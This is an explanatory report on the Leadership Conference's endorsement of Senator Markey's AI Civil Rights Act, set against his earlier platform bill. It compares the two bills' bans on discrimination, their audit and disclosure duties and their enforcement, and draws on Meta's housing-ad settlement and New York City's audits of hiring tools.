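# The Leadership Conference and Senator Markey's Bills on Algorithmic Discrimination

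## What is the Leadership Conference, and which of Markey's bills has it endorsed?

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a Washington coalition of more than 240 national organizations that campaigns for civil rights laws in the United States. It has endorsed Senator Ed Markey's Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act ("the AI Civil Rights Act"), which would bar companies from using discriminatory algorithms in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important matters. Markey introduced the bill in September 2024 and again in December 2025, and the coalition endorsed both versions. There is no sign in the public record that it ever endorsed his earlier Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act of 2021 ("the platform bill"), which concerned discrimination by websites and social media companies, although many other groups supported both bills.

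### The coalition and the senator

Maya Wiley, a civil rights attorney, is president and CEO of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. She also heads its education and research arm, The Leadership Conference Education Fund, founded in 1969. In September 2023 the two organizations launched the Center for Civil Rights and Technology. The Center works on AI and privacy, voting and platform accountability, and broadband access, according to the Leadership Conference's *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship, Congress Must Do More* (2024). Alejandra Montoya-Boyer is the Center's vice president.

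The Center often speaks alongside other groups. In August 2026, it and seven others commented on a Senate committee's technology bills in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026). The seven included the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a legal organization founded in 1963, and Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC. Both belong to the Leadership Conference, yet each signed under its own name. This matters for the record below because a member's signature does not commit the coalition.

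Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sits on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which received the AI Civil Rights Act in 2024. His seat gives him a vote on the bills the committee considers. A bill normally needs a committee's approval before the full Senate votes on it, and most bills don't get past that stage.

### Algorithmic discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system treats people worse, or produces worse outcomes for them, because of a protected trait such as race, sex or disability. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs used an algorithm called the Care Assessment Needs score to predict patients' health outcomes, and the score underestimated the risks facing Black veterans, according to the Office of Rep. Summer Lee's *Rep. Summer Lee Introducing the Eliminating BIAS Act with Senator Ed Markey* (2024). A Black veteran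 could therefore appear healthier than a white veteran who was just as ill.

Nobody has to intend such a result. Markey (2024), in the Senate speech *Artificial Intelligence*, described these algorithms as "supercharged pattern recognition systems" and compared training one to teaching a dog to fetch. A company feeds in historical information, corrects the output, and repeats this until the system learns the pattern. If that information reflects prejudice, the system can learn the prejudice too. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, makes the same point about hiring software in *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues), an essay collection from the Center.

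This is why the law's distinction between intentional discrimination and disparate impact matters so much for software. A landlord who sets a screening program to reject applicants of a certain religion discriminates intentionally. Disparate impact is an unjustified difference in outcomes between groups, and it doesn't require intent. Most of the argument in a real case is over whether the difference is justified. Under the AI Civil Rights Act, a company whose algorithm produces a gap between groups would have to show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The gap would count as disparate impact if the company failed to show this, or if another practice could serve the same interest with a smaller gap. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would probably not apply to the veterans' case.

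Markey said in 2024 and again in 2025 that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black mortgage applicants than similar white ones, "due in part" to biased approval algorithms. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's campaign page for the bill, *AI Civil Rights Act*, drops the qualifier and attributes the whole gap to the algorithms. The figure, as Markey states it, measures the difference in lenders' decisions but not how much of that difference the software caused.

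Both of Markey's bills would rely mainly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for federal enforcement. Each bill exists in two versions because any bill that has not become law lapses at the end of a two-year Congress. The sponsor must then introduce a new bill, which may have different wording and backers. Strictly speaking, an endorsement therefore applies to only one version.

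### The platform bill, 2021 and 2023

Markey and Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, introduced the platform bill on May 27, 2021. The Office of Sen. Ed Markey (2021) named 13 endorsers. Four were civil rights groups: the Lawyers' Committee, AAJC, Color of Change and the National Hispanic Media Coalition. Five worked mainly on technology and media policy: Public Knowledge, Free Press Action, Access Now, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for Digital Democracy. The other four were Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media.

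The Leadership Conference is not on the list. The groups that signed wanted different things from the bill. AAJC wanted platforms to publish their notices and reports in every language in which they offer service. Public Knowledge, which works on technology policy, liked that individuals could sue. Common Sense Media liked the safety testing, arguing that other products are tested before they reach the market.

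The list may be incomplete, so an organization's absence from it does not prove that the organization did not endorse the bill. Markey's office wrote that the endorsers "include" these 13, and it also quoted a Mozilla vice president praising the bill, although Mozilla is not on the list.

Later documents don't show an endorsement by the coalition either. When Markey and Matsui reintroduced the bill in July 2023, Next TV's *Bill Banning Algorithmic Discrimination Reintroduced* named five backers, all of them from the 2021 list. It presented the five as only some of the bill's backers, so a late endorsement by the coalition remains possible in principle.

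The coalition supported similar ideas in a letter from the period but did not mention the platform bill. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Support a Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law that Safeguards Civil Rights Online* is addressed to the leaders of both parties in Congress, including Speaker Pelosi and Majority Leader Schumer, which dates it to 2021 or 2022. The Leadership Conference, the Lawyers' Committee and 57 other organizations asked Congress to ban the use of personal data to discriminate, require companies to test automated decision systems for bias, and give individuals a right to sue. The Lawyers' Committee belongs to the coalition but again signed separately, and it endorsed Markey's bill only on its own behalf.

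### The AI Civil Rights Act, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the coalition sought the same provisions in another bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Lawyers' Committee, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and 53 other national organizations urged House leaders to postpone work on the bill until they restored its civil rights protections and its requirements for auditing algorithms. Markey's new bill would put protections of this kind into a separate law.

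Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act on September 24, 2024. The advocacy group Free Press lists the Leadership Conference among the bill's endorsers at that point, along with the Lawyers' Committee, the ACLU, the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS and the digital rights group Fight for the Future. This rests on a single source, but Free Press's campaigning arm also endorsed the bill and took part in the launch, and the Leadership Conference's later conduct is consistent with the endorsement. The Leadership Conference also endorsed Markey's Eliminating BIAS Act when Representative Summer Lee introduced the House version in November 2024. That bill would require a civil rights office in every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees AI.

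On November 21, 2024, Markey announced that 54 more organizations had endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, bringing the total to 80 endorsers. That total includes individual AI experts, so slightly fewer than 80 are organizations. The new endorsers included labor, housing, immigration, disability and LGBTQ+ organizations, according to the Office of Sen. Ed Markey's *Senator Markey Celebrates 54 New Endorsements* (2024).

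The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York reintroduced it on December 2, 2025. The Leadership Conference's endorsement of the reintroduced bill is well documented. *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2025) lists the organization second among the endorsers and includes a statement from Wiley. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) confirmed that she also appeared in person at the press conference.

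The 2025 list has about 65 names, fewer than a year earlier, and omits some backers of the first version. For example, the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC) is not on it, though NLIHC's *Senator Markey Introduces "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Civil Rights Act"* (2024) records the group's endorsement. A group may be missing because it did not renew its support in time, rather than because it changed its position. The list includes ten of the platform bill's 13 endorsers, all but Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge.

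### Wiley's reasons

In her written statement, Wiley said that AI is powerful, "so when it discriminates it can supercharge bias." She said discriminatory systems shut qualified people out of jobs, housing, education and health care every day, and wrongly send some people to jail. She supported the bill because it would let the public see how AI works, improve its accuracy and hold the companies that make or use it responsible. She also wanted a "strong pro-civil rights" federal standard.

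At the press conference she made a different argument, aimed at people who think civil rights law benefits only others. According to GBH (2025), the Boston public broadcaster, she said that some 70 million Americans, of every race, have a disability. If an algorithm rejected a qualified applicant because of a facial tic, she said, that would be discrimination "even when it's a white man." TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans and others* (2025) quotes her calling AI "a paradigm shift" and reports that she tied the bill to what she saw as the Trump administration's refusal to accept that civil rights protect everyone.

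Wiley had expressed these views before. In May 2024 she criticized a bipartisan Senate plan for AI, saying its emphasis on innovation and industry overshadowed real harms, and promised to press for civil rights protections in every AI bill. That December, in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024), she listed denials of life-saving care, rejected mortgages and the jailing of innocent people among the results of faulty AI.

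In her statements, she doesn't say how often any of this happens, and the facial tic is a hypothetical case. The shortage of numbers is a fair objection, but it is also part of the argument for the bill. The Lawyers' Committee says on its campaign page that most people never learn that an AI system was used in the decision about them. If that is right, complaints and lawsuits will undercount the problem, and mandatory testing would be one of the few ways to measure it.

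### What the other endorsers wanted

The civil rights groups on the 2025 list mostly wanted companies to check for bias before it harmed anyone. Color of Change, a racial justice organization, stressed action "at the development phase", followed by repairs and independent audits, according to *Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes*, published by his office. UnidosUS used its statement partly to warn Congress against overriding state laws.

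None of the platform bill's 13 named endorsers was a labor union. The AI Civil Rights Act has been endorsed by the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation), the Teamsters, the United Steelworkers and both large teachers' unions, probably because it covers hiring, pay and dismissal wherever they happen, while the platform bill covered only online platforms. Jody Calemine, the AFL-CIO's director of advocacy, wanted employers who use AI to "hire, fire, surveil, and make disciplinary decisions" to disclose how they use it.

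Disability groups say that a system can exclude people by being unusable for them, as well as by scoring them unfairly. The Hearing Loss Association of America made this point on behalf of 50 million Americans with hearing loss. The Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund wanted disabled people to be able to protect themselves against discriminatory systems, and wanted both developers and users held to account. Consumer advocates complained chiefly that the systems are opaque. The National Association of Consumer Advocates asked for protection against complex algorithms that nobody outside the company can inspect.

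Digital rights groups shared that complaint. New America's Open Technology Institute praised the independent audits and the right to human review, but also said that people should make the decisions that shape people's lives, with algorithms in support. The bill does not go that far, because it would regulate algorithms that make such decisions without prohibiting them. Faith groups and investor groups also endorsed the bill, and the Policing Project at NYU School of Law did so because it wanted proof that policing tools improve public safety. With a list this broad, we can infer from an endorsement that a group prefers the bill to current law, but we can infer less about which provisions the group would fight for if Congress began cutting the bill.

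### Where the text came from

The Leadership Conference supported the AI Civil Rights Act, but the bill's wording goes back to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. In March 2019, the Lawyers' Committee and Free Press Action published a model bill against discriminatory uses of personal data (Free Press, 2019). The Lawyers' Committee published a longer model bill, the *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), that December. On its web page for the model bill, David Brody, who managed the committee's digital justice work, said it was meant to give Congress "a roadmap". The Lawyers' Committee listed five civil rights organizations that endorsed it at its launch, including the NAACP and the National Urban League but not the Leadership Conference.

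The drafters adapted the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan 2022 privacy bill that the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had endorsed. They also borrowed concepts from several other proposals, including Markey's own platform bill, according to the Lawyers' Committee's summary of the *Online Civil Rights Act*. Some of Markey's ideas therefore reached his second bill through an outside group's draft.

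A comparison of that draft with the U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* (2024) suggests that Markey took most of the draft's framework but left out some large pieces. Of the bill's 16 sections after the definitions, 13 have the same or nearly the same heading as a section of the model law. The central ban is close to word for word. The model law says a company may not "offer, license, or use" an algorithm in a way that discriminates or causes a disparate impact in important decisions, and the bill adds "promote" and "sell". The exceptions for self-testing, for widening a pool of applicants and for private clubs are the same in substance. The order of the audit process is also the same in substance, starting with a short check for plausible harm and bringing in an independent auditor if the check finds any.

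The model law has 22 such sections, and seven have no counterpart in the bill's table of contents. An entire title on data security, three sections long, is gone. That is where one would expect to find most of what the drafters took from the 2022 privacy bill, although definitions of terms such as "de-identified data" survive. Markey also left out the sections on:

- deceiving voters
- company governance programs
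- labels for AI-generated content
- the denial of Section 230 immunity (the legal shield that protects online services from liability for what others post) to companies whose AI generates the content

The model law would have let people request an explanation of an algorithm's effect on them in certain high-risk situations. The bill replaces this with a study of explanations.

Some smaller edits broaden the model law's protections, and others narrow them. The bill protects more traits, adding age, veteran status and genetic information. In a disparate impact case, the model law requires the complainant to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, while the bill does not specify who must prove it. The bill also defines harm much more narrowly. The model law counts any adverse effect that is more than trivial, but the bill counts such an effect only if it falls on people because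 of a protected trait, involves force, coercion, harassment, intimidation or detention, or infringes a constitutional right. Since plausible harm triggers the outside audit, a program that made seemingly minor errors about everyone equally could need an audit under the model law but not under the bill. The U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) opens with the same sequence of sections as the 2024 bill.

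## What would the 2021 bill have required of online platforms?

The platform bill would have banned websites and apps that host users' content from discriminating when they advertise or offer housing, jobs, credit and similar opportunities. Platforms would also have had to test some of their algorithms for unequal outcomes, explain to users how they rank content, and publish data on their advertising and content moderation (decisions to remove, label or limit posts). The bill did not require outside audits, so platforms would have done the testing themselves. The 2023 version was the same in substance.

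### Which companies it would have covered

The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* (2021), the text that Markey introduced, defines an "online platform" as a public-facing website, app or online service that operates for commercial purposes and "provides a community forum for user generated content". Social networks and video-sharing sites clearly qualify. Free Press Action (2021), which supported the bill, gave Facebook and Google as examples, though only parts of Google, such as YouTube, clearly fit the definition, because a plain search engine has no forum. The bill's definition of user-generated content includes reviews and profiles, so online marketplaces and job sites might qualify too, depending on how broadly courts read "community forum".

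Banks that score loan applications with their own software, tenant-screening companies, and employers that sort résumés by computer are not platforms, so the bill would not have covered them. It also would not have covered the Department of Veterans Affairs' health score.

The bill defines an "algorithmic process" as a computational process that uses personal information or other data to determine the order or manner in which a platform shows, recommends or withholds information. The process doesn't have to involve AI. Read literally, the definition covers a feed that only sorts posts by date.

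The bill would have exempted small platforms from the testing for unequal outcomes, the moderation reports and the advertising library, but they would still have had to obey the bans on discrimination. A platform would have counted as small if it averaged less than $25 million in annual revenue, had fewer than 50 workers, had personal data on fewer than 100,000 people, households or devices, and earned no more than half its revenue from transferring such data.

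### The bans and the safety standard

The bill's central ban would prohibit platforms from processing personal information, or designing their services, in a way that discriminates in advertising or offering housing, employment, credit, insurance, health care or education. A parallel ban covers "places of public accommodation", which the bill defines to include any business that sells to the general public online. A third would prohibit using personal information to deceive or intimidate voters, and is the only one of the three that mentions intent.

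These bans cover conduct that "otherwise makes the opportunity unavailable" because of a protected trait, which is close to the wording of the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court relied on the Act's wording in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, when it held that the Act covers disparate impact. Courts would probably have read Markey's bill the same way, even though its bans do not use the term "disparate impact."

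Age is not among the traits listed in the bill's bans on discrimination, although the Office of Sen. Ed Markey announced that the bill would ban age discrimination. Age appears only in the definition of the demographic information that platforms would report. A platform that hid job ads from people over 50 would not break these bans, though it might break other laws.

The bill would have made two exceptions. Platforms could have used personal information to test themselves for bias, and they could have directed opportunities to underrepresented groups as long as the terms were no worse than those they offered everyone else. The bill would also have given the FTC two years to write rules against unfair or deceptive advertising practices.

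Every algorithmic process would also have to be "safe and effective", terms the bill defines narrowly. A process is safe if it produces no disparate outcome, or if a nondiscriminatory "compelling interest" justifies the outcome and no less discriminatory means would satisfy that interest. A compelling interest is harder for companies to show than the "substantial, legitimate" interest in the AI Civil Rights Act. A process is effective if the platform has taken reasonable steps to ensure that the process can do what the platform intends. An addictive feed that harmed every group equally would therefore be safe under the bill, and probably effective. Markey's office described the standard as a ban on automated processes that "harm users", which is considerably broader than the text.

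### What platforms would have had to disclose

The 2021 bill would have required each platform to give users a plain-language notice, in all of the platform's languages, for each type of algorithm. The notice would explain what personal information the algorithm uses, how the platform collects that information and how the algorithm weighs it.

The FTC would get more detail, but only on request. Each platform would have to keep a record for five years describing its algorithms, its training data, and its tests for accuracy and bias. For algorithms related to housing, jobs, credit, insurance, education or public accommodations, the record would have to include an assessment of whether the algorithm produces disparate outcomes. The platform would write this assessment itself, and nobody outside the company would have to check it. A senior executive would have to certify the public disclosures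 under oath, but not the record or the assessment. This is a weakness because the safety standard refers to the same assessment. A platform that tested carelessly could find no disparity and treat its algorithm as safe until the FTC looked more closely.

In their annual moderation reports, platforms would have had to give the number of moderation decisions, broken down by policy and by whether people or software made them, and the number reversed on appeal. They would also have had to report the number of government demands and aggregate demographic information about the users whose posts they moderated. Platforms would not have had to collect new personal data for these reports, so the demographic figures could have been incomplete.

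Anyone could use the advertising library without an account, and it would keep each ad for two years. Each entry would include the ad, its cost and dates, the advertiser's name, the targeting criteria, and any data about the audience that the platform had given the advertiser.

The bill would also have let users download their personal information in a form they could move to another platform. It would have set up a task force of 13 federal bodies, co-chaired by the FTC and the Justice Department, to study discriminatory uses of data and report to Congress within 180 days, then every two years. The task force's topics would have included hiring software, workplace surveillance and exam proctoring, but it could only have studied these and recommended action.

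### Who could enforce it

| Provision | FTC and state attorneys general | Justice Department | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on discrimination and voter deception by platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety and effectiveness standard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notices, records, reports, ad library and data portability | Yes | No | No |

The FTC would treat a violation as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, which can lead to civil penalties. A state attorney general could seek damages, penalties, restitution or a court order, but could not sue a company while the FTC had a case pending against it for the same violation. Individuals who sued and won could receive $2,500 or their actual losses, whichever was greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Platforms could not use arbitration clauses signed before a dispute to keep these cases out of court.

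### A housing advertisement

Suppose a landlord pays a social network to advertise apartments to every adult in a city. Black people make up 30 percent of the eligible audience but see the ad in only 10 percent of its showings, although the landlord did not ask for this disparity.

It can happen because of the way platforms choose ads. Meta, which owns Facebook, runs an auction each time it has a chance to show a user an ad. It multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adds a score for the ad's quality, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). If the system estimates a 2 percent chance of a click from one user and 1 percent from another, the same bid counts for half as much with the second. If past clicks lower the system's estimates for Black users, the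 apartment ad will lose more of the auctions to reach them.

The platform bill's ban on housing discrimination and its safety standard would both apply. The network might argue that predicting clicks accurately is good for business, but that is unlikely to amount to a compelling interest. Its record for the FTC would have to describe the delivery algorithm, the personal information it uses and any racial disparity it produces. However, the assessment covers each *type* of algorithm, so this ad might never appear in it.

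The public would learn much less. Anyone could look up the ad in the library, but it would look fair, because the entry would show that the landlord had targeted all adults and would not show the race of the people who saw the ad. The library would include audience data only if the platform had shared it with the advertiser, and Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad, as Imana and colleagues point out.

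A Black resident who missed the ad could sue the network, as could the FTC, the state attorney general or the Justice Department. But the resident would first have to learn that the ad existed, so private lawsuits would probably follow an investigation by the government, a journalist or a researcher.

The network might also invoke Section 230, which the bill leaves unchanged. Fight for the Future's *Sen. Ed Markey (D-MA)'s new bill on data harvesting and algorithmic discrimination* (2021) praised that choice, but it lets platforms argue that a landlord's ad is user-generated content, for which they are not liable. The natural response is that the lawsuit concerns how the network chose the ad's audience, not what the landlord wrote.

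### The case against Meta

A year after Markey introduced the bill, the federal government brought a similar case under the Fair Housing Act. It sued Meta on June 21, 2022, alleging that the company's algorithms relied partly on protected traits to determine which Facebook users received housing ads. Meta settled at once and paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty available, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* case page. Under the platform bill's minimum award of $2,500, Meta would have owed more than that to 47 successful plaintiffs.

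The settlement also required Meta to build a system to even out the delivery of housing ads. Austin (2023), writing for Meta in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, explained that the system compares the people who have seen an ad with those eligible to see it, estimating race from surnames and census statistics. It then raises or lowers bids to narrow the gap, which is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the showings. In the apartment example, the two differences are 20 percent each, so the gap is 20 percent. Meta had to keep the racial gap at or below 10 percent for 81 percent of ads with at least 1,000 showings.

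Imana and colleagues tested the system by running pairs of identical ads and labeling one of each pair as housing, which triggered the correction. The ads were for other products, since Meta prohibits unlabeled housing ads. In all 18 tests for race, the correction brought the gap from above 10 percent to below it, as the settlement required. But across all 36 tests, for race and gender, the corrected ads reached about 10 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by about 12 percent. In some tests, both groups saw the ad less. The researchers also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The extra cost therefore came from Meta's design, and fairer delivery does not have to be so expensive.

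The settlement's targets leave other gaps. They count showings instead of people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal, as Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on the same research. Meta could also meet the racial target without correcting its largest campaigns. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all showings.

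An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, confirmed that Meta was meeting its targets, but it worked from figures that Meta supplied and ran no test ads of its own. The reliability of an outside audit depends on the auditor's access to data, though the platform bill would not have required even this limited check. Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department.

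Job ads have changed less. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in October 2023, but in a small test with a single hair-product ad, the researchers found that Black users still received 55 to 60 percent of its showings when it was labeled as a job or credit ad, compared with 60 to 65 percent with no correction and about 43 percent under the housing label. The group Real Women in Trucking filed a federal complaint in 2022 alleging that Meta steered job ads by gender and age. The complaint was still pending when *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) listed it.

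### Free speech and other objections

The most serious objection is that the First Amendment protects ranking and moderating posts as a form of editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to select and order the posts in a feed. The platform bill could apply to such feeds because a social network offers a service to the public online, so it is arguably a place of public accommodation itself. The bans could then cover ordinary posts as well as ads for apartments.

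The moderation reports are also vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with the social network X and found that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. That part required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

Supporters have a good answer on advertising. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed a city to stop a newspaper from sorting its help-wanted ads into columns for men and women. An algorithm that steers job ads by sex does much the same thing less visibly. The majority in *Moody* also declined to decide whether its reasoning covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Supporters could defend the reports by pointing out that Markey's bill would require counts under each platform's own policies and would not make companies define hate speech.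 This answer is weaker because the reports would still force platforms to describe their editorial decisions in detail. The advertising provisions would probably have survived a challenge, but the moderation reports might not have.

Another objection is that testing for racial disparities intrudes on privacy, since a platform must know or estimate users' race to do it. The bill's assurance that platforms need not collect extra data applies only to the moderation reports. Estimates like Meta's are less intrusive but also less accurate.

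### The 2023 version

Markey reintroduced the bill on July 13, 2023, with Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Elizabeth Warren. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* (2023) keeps the original's definitions, duties and remedies, changing only the sponsors and making small corrections. ChatGPT had been public for more than seven months by then, but the bill still defined platforms as having a forum for users' content, so a chatbot without one would probably have been exempt.

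## What would the AI Civil Rights Act require, and who would enforce it?

The AI Civil Rights Act would ban discriminatory algorithms. It would also require companies to check their systems for harm before using them and every year afterward, and to hire an outside auditor if harm was plausible or had occurred. The FTC, the states and individuals could sue, and the penalties could be very large. Of these provisions, the audits are the most likely to disappoint. New York City has required simpler audits of hiring software since 2023, but few large employers have published one, and most of the audits researchers found lack data on some applicants.

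This section uses an invented example throughout. An employer with average annual revenue of $500 million buys a résumé-screening tool from a software company. The tool passes 300 of 1,000 applicants from one racial group and 180 of 1,000 from another, and the employer interviews only those who pass.

### What the bill covers

The 2025 text published by the U.S. Congress concerns "consequential actions", which are acts likely to have a material effect on the cost or terms of important things, or on people's access to them. These include jobs, education, housing, health care, credit, insurance, policing, court proceedings, elections and government benefits, and the FTC could add others. A "covered algorithm" is an AI system, or other software of similar complexity, that makes a decision about a consequential action or helps a person make one, so the hiring tool qualifies even though people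 conduct the interviews.

In the bill's terms, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. A company that builds a tool for its own use is both. The bill does not exempt small businesses, whereas the platform bill excused small platforms from several duties.

The 2024 version would have let the FTC modify the definition of a covered algorithm, including by narrowing it, while the 2025 version lets the agency only add to the definition. The newer version also protects people from discrimination based on immigration status and marital status.

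### The ban on discrimination

The tool passes 30 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second, so the second group's rate is 60 percent of the first's. The bill sets no numerical threshold for a disparity. Federal job discrimination officials have long used the four-fifths rule, which treats a rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of a problem. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard. A court could consult it under Markey's bill but wouldn't have to. If the tool had passed 280 people from the second group, the difference could easily be chance, and the bill doesn't specify whether such a difference would count.

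The employer would then have to justify the gap. It might prove that the tool is necessary because high scorers become better employees, but it would still lose if a fairer alternative worked as well. For example, the tool might penalize breaks in employment, and a version that ignored them might find equally good workers while passing 260 people from the second group.

This is stricter than Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination. Under Title VII, the worker must prove that a better alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Markey's bill doesn't mention a refusal, so an employer could lose because of an alternative it didn't know about. Title VII also normally requires workers to identify the specific practice that caused the gap. The bill presumes that an algorithm is a single practice, so a rejected applicant would not have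 to work out which of the algorithm's inputs caused the gap.

One edit in 2025 could help defendants. The earlier version banned algorithms that contribute to a disparate impact "in" the equal enjoyment of an opportunity, while the new one bans those that do so "in a manner that prevents" equal enjoyment. Under the new wording, the employer might argue that its tool prevented nobody from getting a job, since 180 people in the second group passed. That argument is probably weak, because unequal odds do prevent *equal* enjoyment.

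### The audits, step by step

1. Before the tool goes into use, the software company and the employer each evaluate whether it could plausibly cause harm. Harm here means mainly a more than trivial adverse effect based on a protected trait.
2. A company that finds no plausible harm files a record with the FTC explaining how it reached that conclusion. It does not need an auditor.
3. A company that finds plausible harm hires an independent auditor. The software company's auditor examines the design, training data and test results. The employer's auditor examines how the employer will use the tool, whether it is proportionate to its purpose, and what process it replaces. Both recommend ways to reduce harm.
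4. Each year, the employer checks whether the tool has actually caused harm. If it finds none, it files that finding with the FTC. If it finds some, it hires an auditor for a full assessment and sends the software company a summary.
5. Each year, the software company reviews the summaries from its customers, compares them with its original tests and decides whether the tool needs changes.

Companies would have 30 days to send each full evaluation, assessment or annual review to the FTC and publish a summary online. They would have to keep these documents for ten years, up from five in the 2024 version. The FTC would eventually put them in a searchable public database, without trade secrets or personal data.

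A material change to the tool restarts the process. A tool already in use when the bill became law would apparently skip the first three steps until it was materially changed, but it would still need the annual checks. Those duties would apply immediately, since no section of the bill delays them. However, the FTC would have two years to specify what a preliminary check must consider, and companies could have to guess until then.

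### Certification, notices and human review

Both companies would also have to certify, based on the evaluations, that the tool is unlikely to cause harm or a disparate impact and that its benefits to the people affected probably outweigh any harms. The ban allows a gap that the employer can justify, but the definition of harm has no exception for justified gaps. Read literally, the bill could make it impossible to certify a tool that the ban permits. The bill also doesn't say who would receive the certification.

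The employer would have to give applicants a notice of no more than 500 words about the tool and their rights. *The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act*, Markey's summary, which follows the 2024 version, says people would get this notice before they interact with an algorithm. But both versions of the bill say "upon" the first interaction, and if the company has no relationship with the person, it need only post the notice on its website. An applicant might therefore learn about the tool after it had rejected them.

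The bill leaves the FTC to define most of the right to a human decision. Within two years, the agency would have to write rules on when people can refuse an algorithmic decision and have a person decide instead, and when they can appeal one to a person afterward. Until then, neither right would have any practical effect. The FTC must consider feasibility, so it could decide that an employer with 2,000 applicants need not have a person read every résumé but must hear appeals from people whose data contained errors.

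### Who could sue, and for how much

The FTC would enforce the bill as it enforces its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. It would also gain authority over banks, airlines, telecommunications carriers and nonprofits, which are largely outside its reach today. The nonprofits include many hospitals and universities. The bill would let the FTC hire up to 500 more people for this work and authorize the money, but Congress would have to provide it separately. The 2025 version drops the 2024 version's plan to recruit auditors through the United States Digital Service.

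A state could seek $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of the company's average annual revenue over three years, whichever is greater. In the example, 4 percent is $20 million. At the first group's pass rate, 120 more applicants from the second group would have succeeded. If a court counted each of those lost places as a violation, the per-violation total would be $1.8 million, so the state would seek the $20 million.

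The bill doesn't say how to count violations, but the method would hardly matter for this employer. Even if each of the 820 rejected applicants in the second group counted as a violation, the total would be $12.3 million, and the 4 percent figure would apply unless the court found at least 1,334 violations. That figure would also apply to minor offenses, because the bill sets the same penalty for a defective notice as for discrimination. A state could choose not to seek the penalty, but the bill provides no smaller one.

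Individuals could sue alone or as a class after notifying the FTC and their state attorney general. A court could award three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees. An employer could not block these suits with an arbitration clause or class-action waiver signed before the dispute. By comparison, workers who win a disparate impact case under Title VII can get back pay but no punitive damages.

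With a fixed sum, the rejected applicants don't have to prove they lost wages. Hardly any of the 820 could, because nobody could say which 120 of them would have passed a fairer test. But all 820 might then claim $15,000, although at least 700 would have failed the fairer test too.

### Evidence from New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 5, 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*. An independent auditor must calculate each year how people of different sexes and races fare, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the invented tool's ratio of 0.6 and keep using it without violating Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

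Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116, published between July 2023 and November 2024. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 percent used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Of the 116 audits, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8, and 83 percent were missing the race or sex of some applicants.

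Missing data can make a ratio nearly meaningless. The researchers calculated how far each result could move if all the applicants of unknown race or sex belonged to a single group. In the hiring example, suppose that 200 more people applied without stating their race, all from the second group. That group's pass rate would be 15 percent (180 of 1,200) if the tool rejected them all and about 32 percent (380 of 1,200) if it passed them all. Compared with the first group's 30 percent, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.06. In the real audits, 70 percent of ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption, compared with 28 percent if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

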